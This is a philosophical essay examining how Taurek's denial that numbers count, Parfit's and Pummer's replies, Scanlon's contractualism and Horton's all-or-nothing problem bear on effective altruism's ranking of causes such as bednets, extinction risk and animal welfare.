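# Anti-aggregationist and deontological objections to effective altruism's ranking of causes

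## Why might it not matter how many people we save?

Effective altruism is the project of using resources such as time and money to help others as much as possible. Effective altruists compare individual charities. They also practice cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health, animal suffering and existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), to decide where resources should go. Both kinds of comparison usually depend on aggregation, which is combining the claims of different people so that many together can outweigh one. For example, an analyst aggregates when ranking a charity that saves five lives above one that saves a single life for the same money.

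Deontological moral views deny that people must always produce the best outcome, or even that they always may. These views include constraints, which forbid acts such as harming or stealing even when those acts would produce the best outcome, so a doctor may not take an unwilling person's kidney to save a stranger. They also include permissions not to help, so nobody has to lose both legs to save a stranger's life. A donor can accept all of this and still count lives once she has decided to give. The philosopher John Taurek made the most direct challenge to counting lives. He thought that numbers, in themselves, should not count for any of us.

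### One drug, six patients

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrows a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a drug, and six people will certainly die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think the owner ought to save the five. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, treats this as common sense but adds that a sound justification for it has proved surprisingly hard to find. The usual justification is that five deaths are worse than one, other things being equal, and that someone who can prevent only one of two bad things ought to prevent the worse one.

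Taurek's argument against this starts with what David may do. Suppose the drug belongs to David. He may take it himself without wronging any of the five. None of them has a claim on his drug, so the five together have no claim on it either, and if they attacked him and took it they would be murderers. Now suppose the drug belongs to somebody else, who has made no promise to any of the six and is not their doctor or parent. If David may put his own survival before that of the five, this owner may also put David's survival first, unless it is wrong to care about David's welfare as much as David does. So any such owner may give David the drug, and none has a duty to save the five.

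Taurek has a second argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the owner knows and likes David. Many people who would normally insist on saving the five would let her save her friend. Yet liking someone is a weak excuse for ignoring a real duty. An army doctor who owes treatment to five soldiers cannot refuse them because she would prefer to treat a foreign friend. Taurek infers that if a mere preference is enough to cancel the duty to save the five, there was never such a duty.

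Taurek accepts that David's death would be worse for David, and that the deaths of the five would be worse for each of the five, but he does not accept that the five deaths are simply worse. He imagines David responding to that claim by asking "Worse for whom?" Taurek argues that anyone who accepts the claim must say that David ought to prefer the outcome in which he dies, yet Taurek sees no moral failing in a man who prefers to live.

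This position rests on Taurek's view of what makes a death bad. He cares about the loss *to* a person, and only derivatively, if at all, about the loss *of* a person. A person will miss a lost arm, whereas Michelangelo's Pietà will not. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, their owner will naturally choose to save the five, because she would lose five times as much if they burned. Taurek will not think of people in this way. Someone who dies loses no more because four or forty-nine others die too, so none of the five would suffer a greater loss than David.

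Taurek thinks most people already reason like this about pain. Suppose a stranger could spare each member of a crowd a minor headache by agreeing to suffer something much worse. No single member could decently ask this of her. Taurek thinks it would be no better for them to ask as a group and cite their numbers, because however many of them there are, none would suffer more than a minor headache.

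An owner who cares equally about all six people therefore has no reason to favour either side. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between the five and David, giving each of the six an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people against one. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek only reports what he would do, though some readers have taken him to mean that the owner *must* toss the coin. On this reading, the owner may also save the five, or David, without tossing a coin.

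### A ship for the neighbours

Taurek considers a case that seems to count against his view. A volcano erupts on an island, leaving many people waiting for rescue at the north end and a handful at the south. The captain of the only Coast Guard ship tosses a coin and heads south. Taurek is willing to agree that the captain should have gone north, but only because the ship is not the captain's own. The islanders have paid for it, or at least have an equal claim on it as citizens. They could all have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the larger number, since that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue if they don't know which end of the island they will be on. On this account, the captain owes it to them to follow that policy, whether or not the deaths in the north would be worse in themselves.

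The justification weakens if most of the population lives permanently in the north. The southerners would then know in advance that they were contributing as much as the northerners for less protection, and Taurek thinks they could fairly hold out for better terms.

A private donor differs from the captain because the people she might help own no share in her money. Taurek closes his article with such a case. The islanders now have their ship, and the people on a nearby volcanic island are too poor to buy one. The ship's owners are willing to help when they are in no danger themselves. They could rescue their neighbours in order of IQ without violating anyone's rights. But if they want a policy that shows equal concern for each person's survival, they will reject the ranking by IQ and, if they are like most of us, send the ship first to the port where most people live. Taurek doubts that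 this shows equal concern for the few at the other end of the island.

Taurek was describing philanthropy decades before effective altruism had a name. His reasoning about the two ports also applies to two charities. A donor can pay to protect five people from a deadly disease or, for the same sum, treat one person with a different deadly disease. On Taurek's view, she may do either. Even if a ranking of the two charities correctly showed how many people each one saves, she would be free to ignore it. A government aid agency may look more like the Coast Guard, but its obligations of this kind are to the taxpayers who fund it. Foreign recipients have no more of a share in its budget than the poorer islanders have in the ship.

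Some of cause prioritization would survive if Taurek were right. He compares losses one person at a time, and would prevent the greater loss if the difference were large enough. So a donor could still consider how severe a problem is for each person who has it.

Accepting Taurek's view does not require excusing waste. In what philosophers call a no-conflict case, the larger group includes the smaller, as when a rescuer can save Bob or save both Bob and Cait. In a conflict case, saving the larger group means abandoning someone in the smaller one, as when a rescuer can save Al or save Bob and Cait. Taurek put overlapping groups aside in a footnote, but Muñoz argues that even someone who ignores numbers can condemn saving only Bob, because Cait then dies for nothing. A donor choosing between two charities that help different people faces a conflict case, where Taurek's denial that numbers count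 matters.

### The arm and the life

The best-known reply came a year later. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) attacked the step from what David may do for himself to what a third party may do for David, using a case in which numbers play no part. We can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, and we lose nothing either way. Nearly everyone thinks we ought to save the life. Yet most people also think the man whose arm is at stake may save his arm if the choice is his. By Taurek's step, whatever he may do for himself we may do for him, so we may save his arm and let the other stranger die.

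Taurek had already considered this example and accepted the result. For Parfit it is a reason to reject the step. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- We ought to save the stranger's life when it costs us nothing.
- We need not save it at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save it cannot depend on whether *we* are the ones who would lose the arm.

A strict utilitarian might drop the second claim, but most people will drop the third. Parfit calls the permission to save one's own arm agent-relative. It allows each person to give priority to himself, which doesn't imply that he may give the same priority to a stranger. Parfit adds that Taurek never mentions such permissions and so never argues against them.

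Parfit also attributes to Taurek the view that we may relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony. This seems less fair, because Taurek thinks that when the gap between two losses is wide enough, even the person facing the smaller one should prefer that the other person be spared, and agony against a minor pain is plausibly such a case. The example of the arm and the life is enough for Parfit's purpose anyway.

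Taurek hoped to show that anyone who lets David keep his own drug must also give up the duty to save the five. Parfit's reply avoids this conclusion, because David may keep the drug to save his own life, while an owner with no stake in the matter lacks that justification. A similar reply applies to the argument from friendship. If the owner loves David, his death would be a terrible loss to her, and an agent-relative permission can allow her to save him. If he is a mere acquaintance, most people would rather give up the permission to save him than the duty to save the five.

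This reply does not answer Taurek's other claim, that there is no sum of losses for anyone to weigh, which Parfit addresses separately. He argues that a person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches to be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty people have one headache each, the headaches still involve about as much suffering. The claim is only that together they might be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. As for David's preference for staying alive, Parfit thinks a man can prefer the worse of two outcomes without moral failing when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him.

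Parfit also suggests why the crowd with headaches seems so shabby. The person they ask to suffer would end up worst off, and people tend to give priority to the worst off. To test this, he asks whether we should save one deaf person from paralysis or any number of paralysed people from deafness. The single person faces the greater harm, but would end up no worse off than the others. If the case for helping the one now looks much weaker, then the earlier reaction came from concern for the worst off, and doesn't support the idea that harms to different people cannot be added.

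This shows that the idea of a sum of suffering makes sense, but not that the sum matters morally. Parfit recognizes that Taurek may have meant to deny only that it matters. Parfit's reply relies mostly on how hard it is to believe that a million people suffering would be no worse than one person suffering. His closing argument appeals to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

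Muñoz uses an analogy with voting to argue that treating people as equals does not by itself require saving the greater number. Majority rule treats voters as equals because swapping the names on two ballots never changes the result. Unanimity rule passes the same test, since every voter has a veto, no matter who they are. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, since one person on the other side is enough to block a duty to save the many. Under majority rule, however, one changed vote will also break a tie. Scanlon's tie-breaking argument for saving the greater number relies on that feature, and Muñoz finds no way to derive it from equality alone. He still considers Taurek's position nearly incredible, but he conjectures that no premises acceptable to both sides will settle the matter.

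So Taurek's argument that common sense is already committed to his conclusion fails. His position is still consistent, but few people can believe it. A defender of effective altruism might be content with that, but it would be better to explain *why* five lives outweigh one, especially in a way that a deontologist could accept.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason helps to make an act obligatory, while a permitting reason can make an act permissible without helping to make it obligatory. If a rescuer can save a dying stranger without any sacrifice, nothing opposes the requiring reason to save him, and she must do so. If she would lose both legs in the rescue, that loss is a permitting reason, and she may refuse, although the rescue would still be the better thing to do. If the rescue would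 instead crush the legs of an unwilling bystander, that harm is a requiring reason against it, and the rescue becomes wrong. The moral effect of the same injury therefore depends on whether the rescuer or someone else would suffer it. Parfit insisted on this difference between oneself and others, and Taurek denied it.

Pummer argues that the number of people we can save matters because requiring reasons combine. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or both B and C, without sacrificing anything herself. The requiring reasons to save B and C together outweigh the requiring reason to save A, and no permitting reason is strong enough to make saving A permissible, so she acts wrongly if she saves A.

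Pummer rejects a tempting shortcut to this conclusion. On this argument, saving B and C is better than saving B alone, and saving B alone is morally equivalent to saving A, so saving B and C is better than saving A. The problem is the second premise, because A and B are different people, and a rescuer who exchanges one for the other has abandoned somebody, even if the number of survivors stays the same.

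Combining reasons also creates a problem. If the reasons to save two lives add up, so should the reasons to save B's life and C's finger, and together these would slightly outweigh the reason to save A's life. Yet it does not seem wrong to save A. Pummer answers that for each person there is both a requiring reason to save them and a permitting reason to save that particular person, which he calls an individualist permitting reason. This gives the rescuer some leeway to choose A for A's sake, even when the other side has slightly more at stake.

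Suppose, for illustration, that the requiring reason to save a life has a strength of 100, the requiring reason to save a finger has a strength of 1, and the individualist permitting reason to save someone's life has a strength of 10. Saving the smaller group is permissible if the requiring and permitting reasons to save it are together at least as strong as the requiring reasons to save the larger group.

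| Choice | Smaller side | Larger side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's life, or B's life and C's finger | 100 + 10 = 110 | 101 | Either is permissible |
| A's life, or two other lives | 100 + 10 = 110 | 200 | Save the two |
| 100 lives or 101 others, if permitting reasons add up | 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 | 10,100 | Either is permissible |
| 100 lives or 101 others, if only one permitting reason counts | 10,000 + 10 = 10,010 | 10,100 | Save the 101 |
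| 100 lives or 200 others | 11,000 or 10,010 | 20,000 | Save the 200 |

Whether a rescuer must save 101 people rather than 100 depends on whether individualist permitting reasons accumulate as requiring reasons do, which the two small cases do not settle. If they do, what matters is the ratio between the groups. With these figures, a rescuer could save 100 people and leave 110 to die, but would have to save the larger group if it numbered 111. If they do not accumulate, a single extra life is always enough to require saving the larger group, while an extra finger never is. Muñoz cites Pummer's book for moderate versions of Taurek's view, on which numbers count only when the difference is big enough, and likens them to a rule that demands a two-thirds majority. These versions fit the view that permitting reasons accumulate. A donor could then choose a charity that saves slightly fewer people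 than another, but not one that saves far fewer.

I think it would be too quick to say that this partly explains the verdicts and partly just restates them, because the strengths come from the verdicts themselves.

The only ground for weighting the individualist permitting reason above a finger and below a life is that people judge the first two choices that way. Someone with different intuitions could choose a different weight. The framework does require some consistency, since a weight chosen for one case must apply in all the others, and a bare list of intuitions would not require this.

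Other accounts fit the same verdicts. Some philosophers hold that two lives are "on a par", meaning that neither is more valuable but they are not exactly equal, so adding a small benefit to one side does not make it better. Muñoz, in a review of Pummer's book, expected Pummer to say this. On both accounts, the rescuer may save A. On Pummer's account, saving B's life and C's finger is better than saving A, but it need not be if the lives are on a par. Muñoz finds Pummer's result odd.

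He also calls the individualist permitting reason an agent-neutral prerogative, meaning that anyone may use it in favour of anyone. This resembles the step in Taurek's argument that Parfit attacked, except that the reason's strength is now capped. But if a rescuer has such a reason to save each person, she presumably has one to save herself, and Muñoz asks why Pummer needs a separate permitting reason based on what she herself would lose. The obvious answer is that people may favour themselves more than they may favour a stranger, but Taurek rejects that claim, and Muñoz would have liked an argument for it.

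Other readers have similar doubts. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a commentary on Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue*, welcomes the new kind of reason but finds that he has not done enough to show that it is plausible or compatible with partial aggregation, the view that claims may combine against a stronger claim only when they are close enough to it in strength. Violetta Igneski's review of the book finds his explanations of limited value to anyone who does not share his intuitions.

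Taurek has no reason to grant that the requiring reasons combine, because he denies that the losses of B and C combine into anything that could outweigh A's. Pummer does have one argument that challenges Taurek's view, which Frances Kamm had made before. If numbers do not count when we rescue people, they should not count when we harm them either. Perhaps someone may save her own life in a way that injures one bystander, but few people would let her injure many. A follower of Taurek must either allow her to injure many or forbid her to injure even one.

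## What does contractualism say about choosing between causes?

A deontologist who finds Taurek's conclusion incredible still needs a reason to save five people rather than one. T. M. Scanlon tried to supply that reason without adding different people's losses together. His contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the view that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, an act is wrong *because* we could not justify it to everyone. A utilitarian can agree that we cannot justify wrong acts to others, but she thinks they are wrong because they fail to do the most good.

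### One complaint at a time

To decide whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, a contractualist looks at people's complaints. A complaint is one person's objection, on their own behalf, to an act or principle. Emma Curran describes two restrictions on complaints in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. People may object only to what a principle does to them, so nobody can complain that it lowers the total happiness in the world. They also may not combine their complaints. The contractualist compares individual complaints in pairs and sides with whoever has the strongest complaint.

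Scanlon's best-known example takes place during a World Cup final. Jones, a technician in the room that transmits the match, has touched some exposed wires and is getting very painful shocks. We can free him only by switching off the equipment, which would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. The total annoyance of millions of viewers may well exceed Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks we should free him anyway, because each viewer can complain only about ten missed minutes, and no one suffers the combined annoyance.

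Scanlon uses a tie-breaking argument to avoid Taurek's conclusion, which the same reasoning might seem to support because five deaths are no worse for any one person than a single death. Suppose a rescuer can save either Al or Bob. Their complaints are equally strong, so she may save either. Now suppose Cait is with Bob, and the rescuer can save both of them or Al. If she saves Al or tosses a coin, she does just what she might have done if Cait had not been there, and Cait can object to this on her own behalf. Al's and Bob's complaints balance each other, so Cait's breaks the tie, and the rescuer should save Bob and Cait.

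This argument relies on what Muñoz calls Responsiveness, the principle that one more person on either side always breaks a tie. It is the feature of majority rule that he could not derive from equality. Scanlon might say that each person deserves the power to break ties. But Taurek's rule gives people more power of another kind, because a single person can turn a certain defeat into a tie. Muñoz finds Responsiveness plausible, and a contractualist can simply adopt it, but she cannot then claim to have refuted Taurek from premises he accepts.

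If the tie-breaker works, contractualists can accept much of ordinary charity evaluation. When two programmes protect people from the same danger equally well, the donor should choose the one that reaches more people for the money. Contractualists begin to disagree with effective altruism when the stakes for each person differ, and the disagreement grows once we consider risk.

### What risk does to a complaint

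Donors seldom know whose life their money will save, so a contractualist has to decide how to measure complaints under uncertainty. She can judge them ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what actually happens to each person. In Curran's example, exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease, and nobody can tell who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous, and the nausea is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Everyone is therefore better off without the pill ex ante, but ex post one person would die without it, while the worst complaint anyone could have against it is nausea.

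Suppose a donor can pay for a treatment that is certain to save one woman, who will otherwise die. For the same money, the donor could instead protect a million people from a disease that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing each of them. This would save 1,000 lives on average.

Ex ante, the woman's complaint is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's, so the donor must save her. This would still be true if a billion people had competing complaints.

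The ex post verdict depends on how the risks are connected. If they are independent, between 900 and 1,100 people will almost certainly die without the donation. Nobody knows who they will be, but each of them stands to lose as much as the woman does, so Scanlon's tie-breaker favours protecting the million. If the risk is shared, either everyone dies or nobody does, and the chance that the donation saves nobody is 999 in 1,000. Curran argues that a contractualist must then discount each of the million complaints by 99.9%, so the verdict is again to help the woman.

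Reducing the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. But each of the 8 billion gains only a 1 in 10,000 better chance of survival, and extinction is a clear case of a shared risk.

| Option | Average lives saved | Each person's gain in chance of survival | What probably happens | Ex ante verdict against one certain rescue | Ex post verdict |
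|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a million, independent risks | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 people live who would have died | Save the one | Protect the million |
| Protect a million, shared risk | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Nobody's fate changes | Save the one | Save the one |
| Cut extinction risk by 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Nobody's fate changes | Save the one | Save the one |

The ex post verdicts depend on discounting unlikely complaints, which some ex post contractualists refuse to do. Without a discount, 8 billion possible victims of extinction would each have a complaint as strong as the woman's, and the tie-breaker would favour them. But anyone a falling aeroplane might conceivably kill would also have a full-strength complaint against air travel, so this version of contractualism seems to forbid far too much.

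Ex ante contractualism also has unattractive results. In a case from Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, a hazard will cost one identified man in Florida a leg unless it is redirected to California, where it would expose each of forty million people to a small risk of death. If the redirected hazard is bound to kill exactly one of them, each still has only a 1 in 40 million chance of being that person. The man in Florida is otherwise certain to lose his leg, so an ex ante contractualist has to redirect the hazard, even though someone will die as a result.

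### If contractualism, then bednets?

Rethink Priorities' post *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, applies the ex ante version to a real choice that effective altruists face. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that compares causes, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets.

They begin with Jones, whose case suggests that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than far more tiny ones. They then argue that the same holds for risks of harm. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Removing the danger to the 200 would save two lives on average, while helping Amy would save half a life, but contractualists should probably help Amy. Lastly, they argue that a donation for bednets lowers some people's risk of death by much more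 than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anyone's. They treat 1 in 10,000 as a common assumption about how much such efforts might reduce extinction risk. Counting future people does not strengthen the case for preventing extinction, because any particular future person is so unlikely ever to exist that her claim is weaker still.

The second step depends on the ex ante view. Fischer and his co-author defend it partly with the philosopher Johann Frick's argument about mass vaccination. A vaccine can be in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will seriously harm a few recipients. An ex ante contractualist can approve of the programme, but an ex post contractualist has to explain why the people harmed have no decisive complaint.

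The paper's conclusion is conditional, as its title indicates. It does not argue that contractualism is true, only that people who give it some credence should take its different ranking of causes into account. It also concedes that contractualists should favor work on AI risk over bednets if AI were likely enough to kill people alive today and the work lowered that risk enough. The severity of a harm can also compensate for its improbability. A person who could avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of fifty years of torture may have a stronger claim than someone who could avoid a 1 in 10 chance of dying. But according to the paper, efforts to prevent futures with such extreme suffering probably don't have even that much chance of success.

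Commenters in the forum thread *If contractualism then AMF* pointed out that a bednet also changes one person's chances only slightly. One of them assumed that it cuts the risk of death by about 1 percentage point. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), was receiving about $100 million a year from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and even that sum would cut each recipient's risk by only 1 point. More money for bednets mostly protects more people, while more money for preventing a global catastrophe lowers the same risk further for everyone. A contractualist might therefore favour bednets for a small gift and catastrophic risk for a very large one. The commenter thought many people concerned about AI would expect $100 million to reduce the risk by more than a percentage point. He also described a case that favours bednets. If people with weak immune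 systems catch malaria at a rate of 300 cases per 1,000 a year and half of those infected die, a net might cut their risk by 15 points, more than almost anyone hopes to achieve against extinction. Someone replied that these were the right numbers to argue about, but expected them to favour AMF because AI risk is so hard to reduce.

A worse problem for the post is that its reasoning also counts against bednets. If someone who would gain 1 percentage point in their chance of survival has a much stronger claim than someone who would gain a hundredth of a point, then someone whose rescue is certain has a much stronger claim than either. An ex ante contractualist who prefers bednets to preventing extinction should therefore prefer one very expensive operation to a thousand bednets, although the nets would save ten lives on average. The ex post view looks more favourable to AMF, because malaria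 deaths are independent enough that a large distribution will almost certainly save many people, each with as much to lose as the patient who needs the operation. This defence does not apply to preventing extinction. The post's ranking is therefore easier to reach from the ex post view, which the post rejects.

Another commenter objected that Scanlon's theory is about which *principles* people could reasonably reject, and does not require us to compare claims to aid. This could matter because, if nobody knew whether they would one day need the operation or the bednet, everyone would have better prospects under a policy of saving more lives, and even an ex ante contractualist could endorse it. Taurek's Coast Guard captain relied on the same reasoning, and it has the same weakness here, because a donor in a rich country knows that she will never need a bednet. The argument works only if the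 contractualist asks people to set aside what they know about their own position, which Scanlon does not do.

### The far future and a volcano

Longtermists hold that improving the very far future is a leading moral priority, mainly because so many people may live in it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view, think it reasonable to expect at least a quadrillion. Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. She grants longtermists that future people have the same sort of complaints as we do, and that our choices will not affect how many of them there are. But we are bad at steering distant events, so what we do now can improve any one future person's prospects by only a tiny amount, which makes their ex ante complaints very weak. Their ex post complaints are usually weak as well, because asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile AI pose shared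 risks. Curran concludes that it will often be wrong to spend money on the far future when it could help people who urgently need it now.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that the strength of a complaint depends on how much we can change the risk, so even a quite likely catastrophe produces only weak complaints if we can barely reduce its risk. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also finds a conflict between anti-aggregative views and strong longtermism, which holds that we often ought to choose the option that is best for the very long run.

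The best reply is one that Curran raises against herself. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect them with an engineering project, which would save 5,000 lives on average, or pay to treat one man, Donald, who will otherwise die. Each resident's complaint is tiny, and the risk is shared, so contractualists seem to have to choose Donald on either measure. Few people would accept this choice from a government, and Curran agrees that it is hard to endorse.

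She offers two answers, both ex post. The first is that a government that guards against many different disasters can be almost certain of saving lives eventually, so it can justify the whole programme even if it could not justify each project. She admits that this does not justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, and that it would let a government justify useless projects by adding them to a successful programme. Her other answer is that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably work when disaster strikes. The chance that they save lives is low only because disasters are rare, and it rises as we consider longer periods. By contrast, we do not know whether our efforts to affect the far future will work at all.

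This second answer is more convincing, but it also reduces the conflict with longtermism. An asteroid-deflection system that worked whenever anyone needed it would be much like an evacuation plan, even if its first use came in ten thousand years. Curran accepts that ex post contractualists can favour reliable long-term projects like this. They cannot favour speculative work with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, the kind that most depends on adding up small chances.

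In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) defends a weaker longtermism on deontological grounds. He argues that future people already have rights against us as "expected persons", people sufficiently likely to exist, although their rights are less stringent than ours. We would wrong them if we chose trivial benefits for ourselves over preventing the worst effects of climate change. When the interests are equally weighty, he gives priority to people alive now. His view gives us a reason to take the future seriously, but it barely affects Curran's argument, because in Floris's example we know that climate change will dramatically affect future lives and we have a policy that helps.

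### Can a hen have a complaint?

Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of animals among the areas where critics find Scanlon's view implausible. A hen cannot reject a principle or understand a justification. Scanlon limits his theory to what we owe to each other, so he can say that cruelty to hens is wrong in some broader sense. But then his theory doesn't help a donor compare an animal charity with a malaria charity.

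He also considers letting a trustee object on an animal's behalf. Each hen's complaint would then be considered separately. Floris points out that someone who thinks animals have a lower moral status can still hold that severe pain for an animal matters more than slight pain for a human. So a campaign against cages might take priority over minor comforts for people. But if a child's death is grounds for a much stronger complaint than a hen's suffering, the contractualist must save the child, whether the campaign would help a hundred hens or a billion. Many effective altruists rank farm animals highly because there are so many of them, and this version of contractualism gives that fact almost no weight.

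### Ways to count more people

Comparing claims in pairs is appealing partly because it fits the idea that we owe every duty to some individual. If the rescuer saves Al instead of Bob and Cait, it is hard to say whom she has wronged, since neither Bob nor Cait had a stronger claim than Al. On Pummer's account, the requiring reasons to save Bob and Cait combine, so she acts wrongly even if she did not owe the rescue to either of them in particular. There is separate support for the view that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone. A policy that uses up natural resources may also change who is born, so the people who later live with the damage would not have existed otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, but it can still seem wrong. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that Pummer can defend effective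 altruism while avoiding controversial moral theory. Pummer can hardly avoid it here, because a contractualist will ask where a requiring reason comes from if not from someone's claim.

A different argument moves in small steps from agony to mild pain. Suppose we can spare one person a year of agony or spare each of a thousand people a year of very slightly milder pain. Nearly everyone would help the thousand. We would also rather help a million people whose pain is slightly milder again than the thousand, and so on, until we reach an immense number of people with mild headaches. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then relieving the headaches is better than relieving the agony. People who reject this conclusion can say that at some step a slight difference in pain outweighs any number of people, or they can deny that "better than"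 carries over. Both replies are hard to accept, but a strict contractualist is in a more difficult position, since she has to help the one person even at the first step.

The usual compromise is partial aggregation, which lets a thousand people in nearly as much pain outweigh one person in agony, but never lets headaches outweigh agony, however many there are. Fischer and his co-author think Scanlon's tie-breaker already leads toward this view. They argue that if we can save either Nora from death or one other person from paraplegia, we should save Nora. But each additional person facing paraplegia could complain if we ignored them, so eventually we should save the larger group instead. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a rescuer can take each additional person into account and still judge that Nora has more at stake than any of them.

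It is also unclear how close in size two harms must be for the smaller to count against the larger. Curran adapts a test from Alex Voorhoeve: the smaller harm counts only if you would be allowed to refuse to suffer it to spare a stranger the larger one. You must cross a slightly dangerous road to save a choking child, so a tiny risk of death does not count against a likely death. Curran concludes that partial aggregation does not help longtermists. In her example, a donor can either save ten patients or fund research that halves 100 million people's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, which starts at 1 in a million. The research would save 50 lives on average, but she thinks the donor must save the ten. Her test is more favorable to bednets. Most people would let you refuse a 1% risk of death, even to save a stranger's life, so the test might allow claims of that size to be added together.

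The main difficulty for partial aggregation appears when there are more than two options. Imagine one charity would save a life, a second would save 1,000 people from losing a leg, and a third would save a million people from breaking one. Suppose a lost leg is serious enough to count against a death, and a broken leg is serious enough to count against a lost leg but not against a death. Then the second charity beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A donor can avoid this cycle by ignoring any claim too weak to count against the strongest one present. She then supports the second charity. But if the first charity closes, she must switch to the third, even though she was never going to support the first.

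Adding the same claim to both sides can also change which charity the donor should choose. If she can choose only between the second and third charities, she should prevent the million broken legs. If each charity would also save one life, a different person in each case, the broken legs no longer count and she should prevent the 1,000 amputations. A partial aggregationist therefore cannot give effective altruists a fixed ranking of causes, because the order of any two may depend on which other causes are being compared.

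## If giving is optional, can it be wrong to give to the less effective charity?

A moderate effective altruist might tell donors that they may keep much of their money, but should give the rest where it helps most. Joe Horton (2017) showed in *The All or Nothing Problem* that these two pieces of advice are surprisingly hard to combine.

Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A passer-by can do nothing, or she can save one child and lose both her arms. She can also save both children, and this too would cost her both arms but nothing more. Horton finds two claims plausible:

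- She may do nothing, because losing both arms is too much to demand of her.
- It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost her nothing extra.

Now suppose she dislikes one of the children. She is willing to save the other, but she is not going to save both. People surely ought to do something permissible rather than something wrong, and the only permissible option left is to do nothing. So a third claim seems to follow:

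- If she is not going to save both children, she ought to save neither.

Horton finds this implausible, because the best moral view would surely not discourage her from saving a child.

The same problem arises with donations. Suppose that giving away $6,000 would be such a sacrifice for a donor that she is allowed to keep it. One charity would save one life with the money, and another would save two. If it is wrong to support the less effective charity, then a donor who won't support the better one should apparently keep her $6,000 and save no one. Horton thinks that people who are willing to give do have a duty to give effectively, and he wants to state that duty without the absurd implication that this donor should give nothing.

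The puzzle arises for people who think donors may decline to give but must give effectively if they do give. A strict utilitarian does not face it, because she thinks she must save both. Someone who thinks donors may give wherever they like does not face it either, because he will not agree that saving only one is wrong. The puzzle is not an objection to aggregation, because the case involves no conflict between the people who could be saved, so even someone who ignores numbers can condemn the smaller rescue.

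Charities usually help different people, though, and a follower of Taurek will then deny that it is wrong to choose the one that saves fewer. So his view gives him no reason to advise the donor to keep her money. He faces the puzzle only when the groups overlap, as when two organisations offer bednets in the same villages and the wasteful one would reach only half of the families the other would.

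### Willing donors and spiteful ones

Horton's own solution is to deny that a passer-by who is willing to make the sacrifice may do nothing. A passer-by who would not lose her arms for either child may still walk away. But if she would lose them to save one, she cannot cite her arms as the reason for letting the other die, so she must save both. If she won't save both, she should still save one. In the same way, a donor who is willing to part with $6,000 must send it to the charity that saves two lives. If she won't send it there, she should still give it to the other charity rather than keep it.

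Horton calls the general principle Optimific Altruism. It includes an exception for people who have a good enough personal reason to do less good.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for Horton's view, one of which concerns heroic sacrifices. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so Horton's view implies that she was only doing her duty, even if she gave up her arms for strangers. Horton knows this and thinks he can still explain such heroism in terms of the sacrifices that people are *willing* to make.

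The other difficulty is that people can be willing to do something and also willing not to do it. Suppose two people both keep their arms, one of whom was willing to lose them but in the end was too attached to them, while the other never considered it. On Horton's view only the first acted wrongly, and Pummer doubts that morality is less demanding for scrooges. The view is just as odd when applied to donors, since a woman who agonises over a gift and finally keeps her money would act wrongly, while a neighbour who never felt any inclination to give would not.

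Tina Rulli worries that a duty to give effectively is too easy to escape if a donor can simply give nothing, so she considers the donor's motive for refusing. In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer describes a similar reply that he reached independently. On this reply, the sacrifice involved in giving excuses a donor only if she refuses in order to avoid that sacrifice. Suppose a donor is about to support the weaker charity, learns that this would be wrong, and keeps the money merely to avoid doing wrong. The reply implies that she has no excuse, because she could have avoided the wrong at no extra cost by giving to the better charity. Pummer does not commit himself to this view, and he also suggests that her refusal might be permissible but reflect badly on her.

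*The Rules of Rescue* gives a case that counts against both Horton and Rulli. You could save a stranger's legs, but you would die doing it. Suppose you are willing to die for this, or that you refuse out of spite towards the stranger and not to save your life. It is very hard to believe that either fact would *require* you to die for someone else's legs. The fact that you would die justifies refusing, even if it isn't why you refuse. Horton could restrict his principle to sacrifices in reasonable proportion to the benefit, but he would need a new argument for the restriction, because his original thought, that people cannot appeal to a sacrifice they are willing to make, applies to sacrifices of any size.

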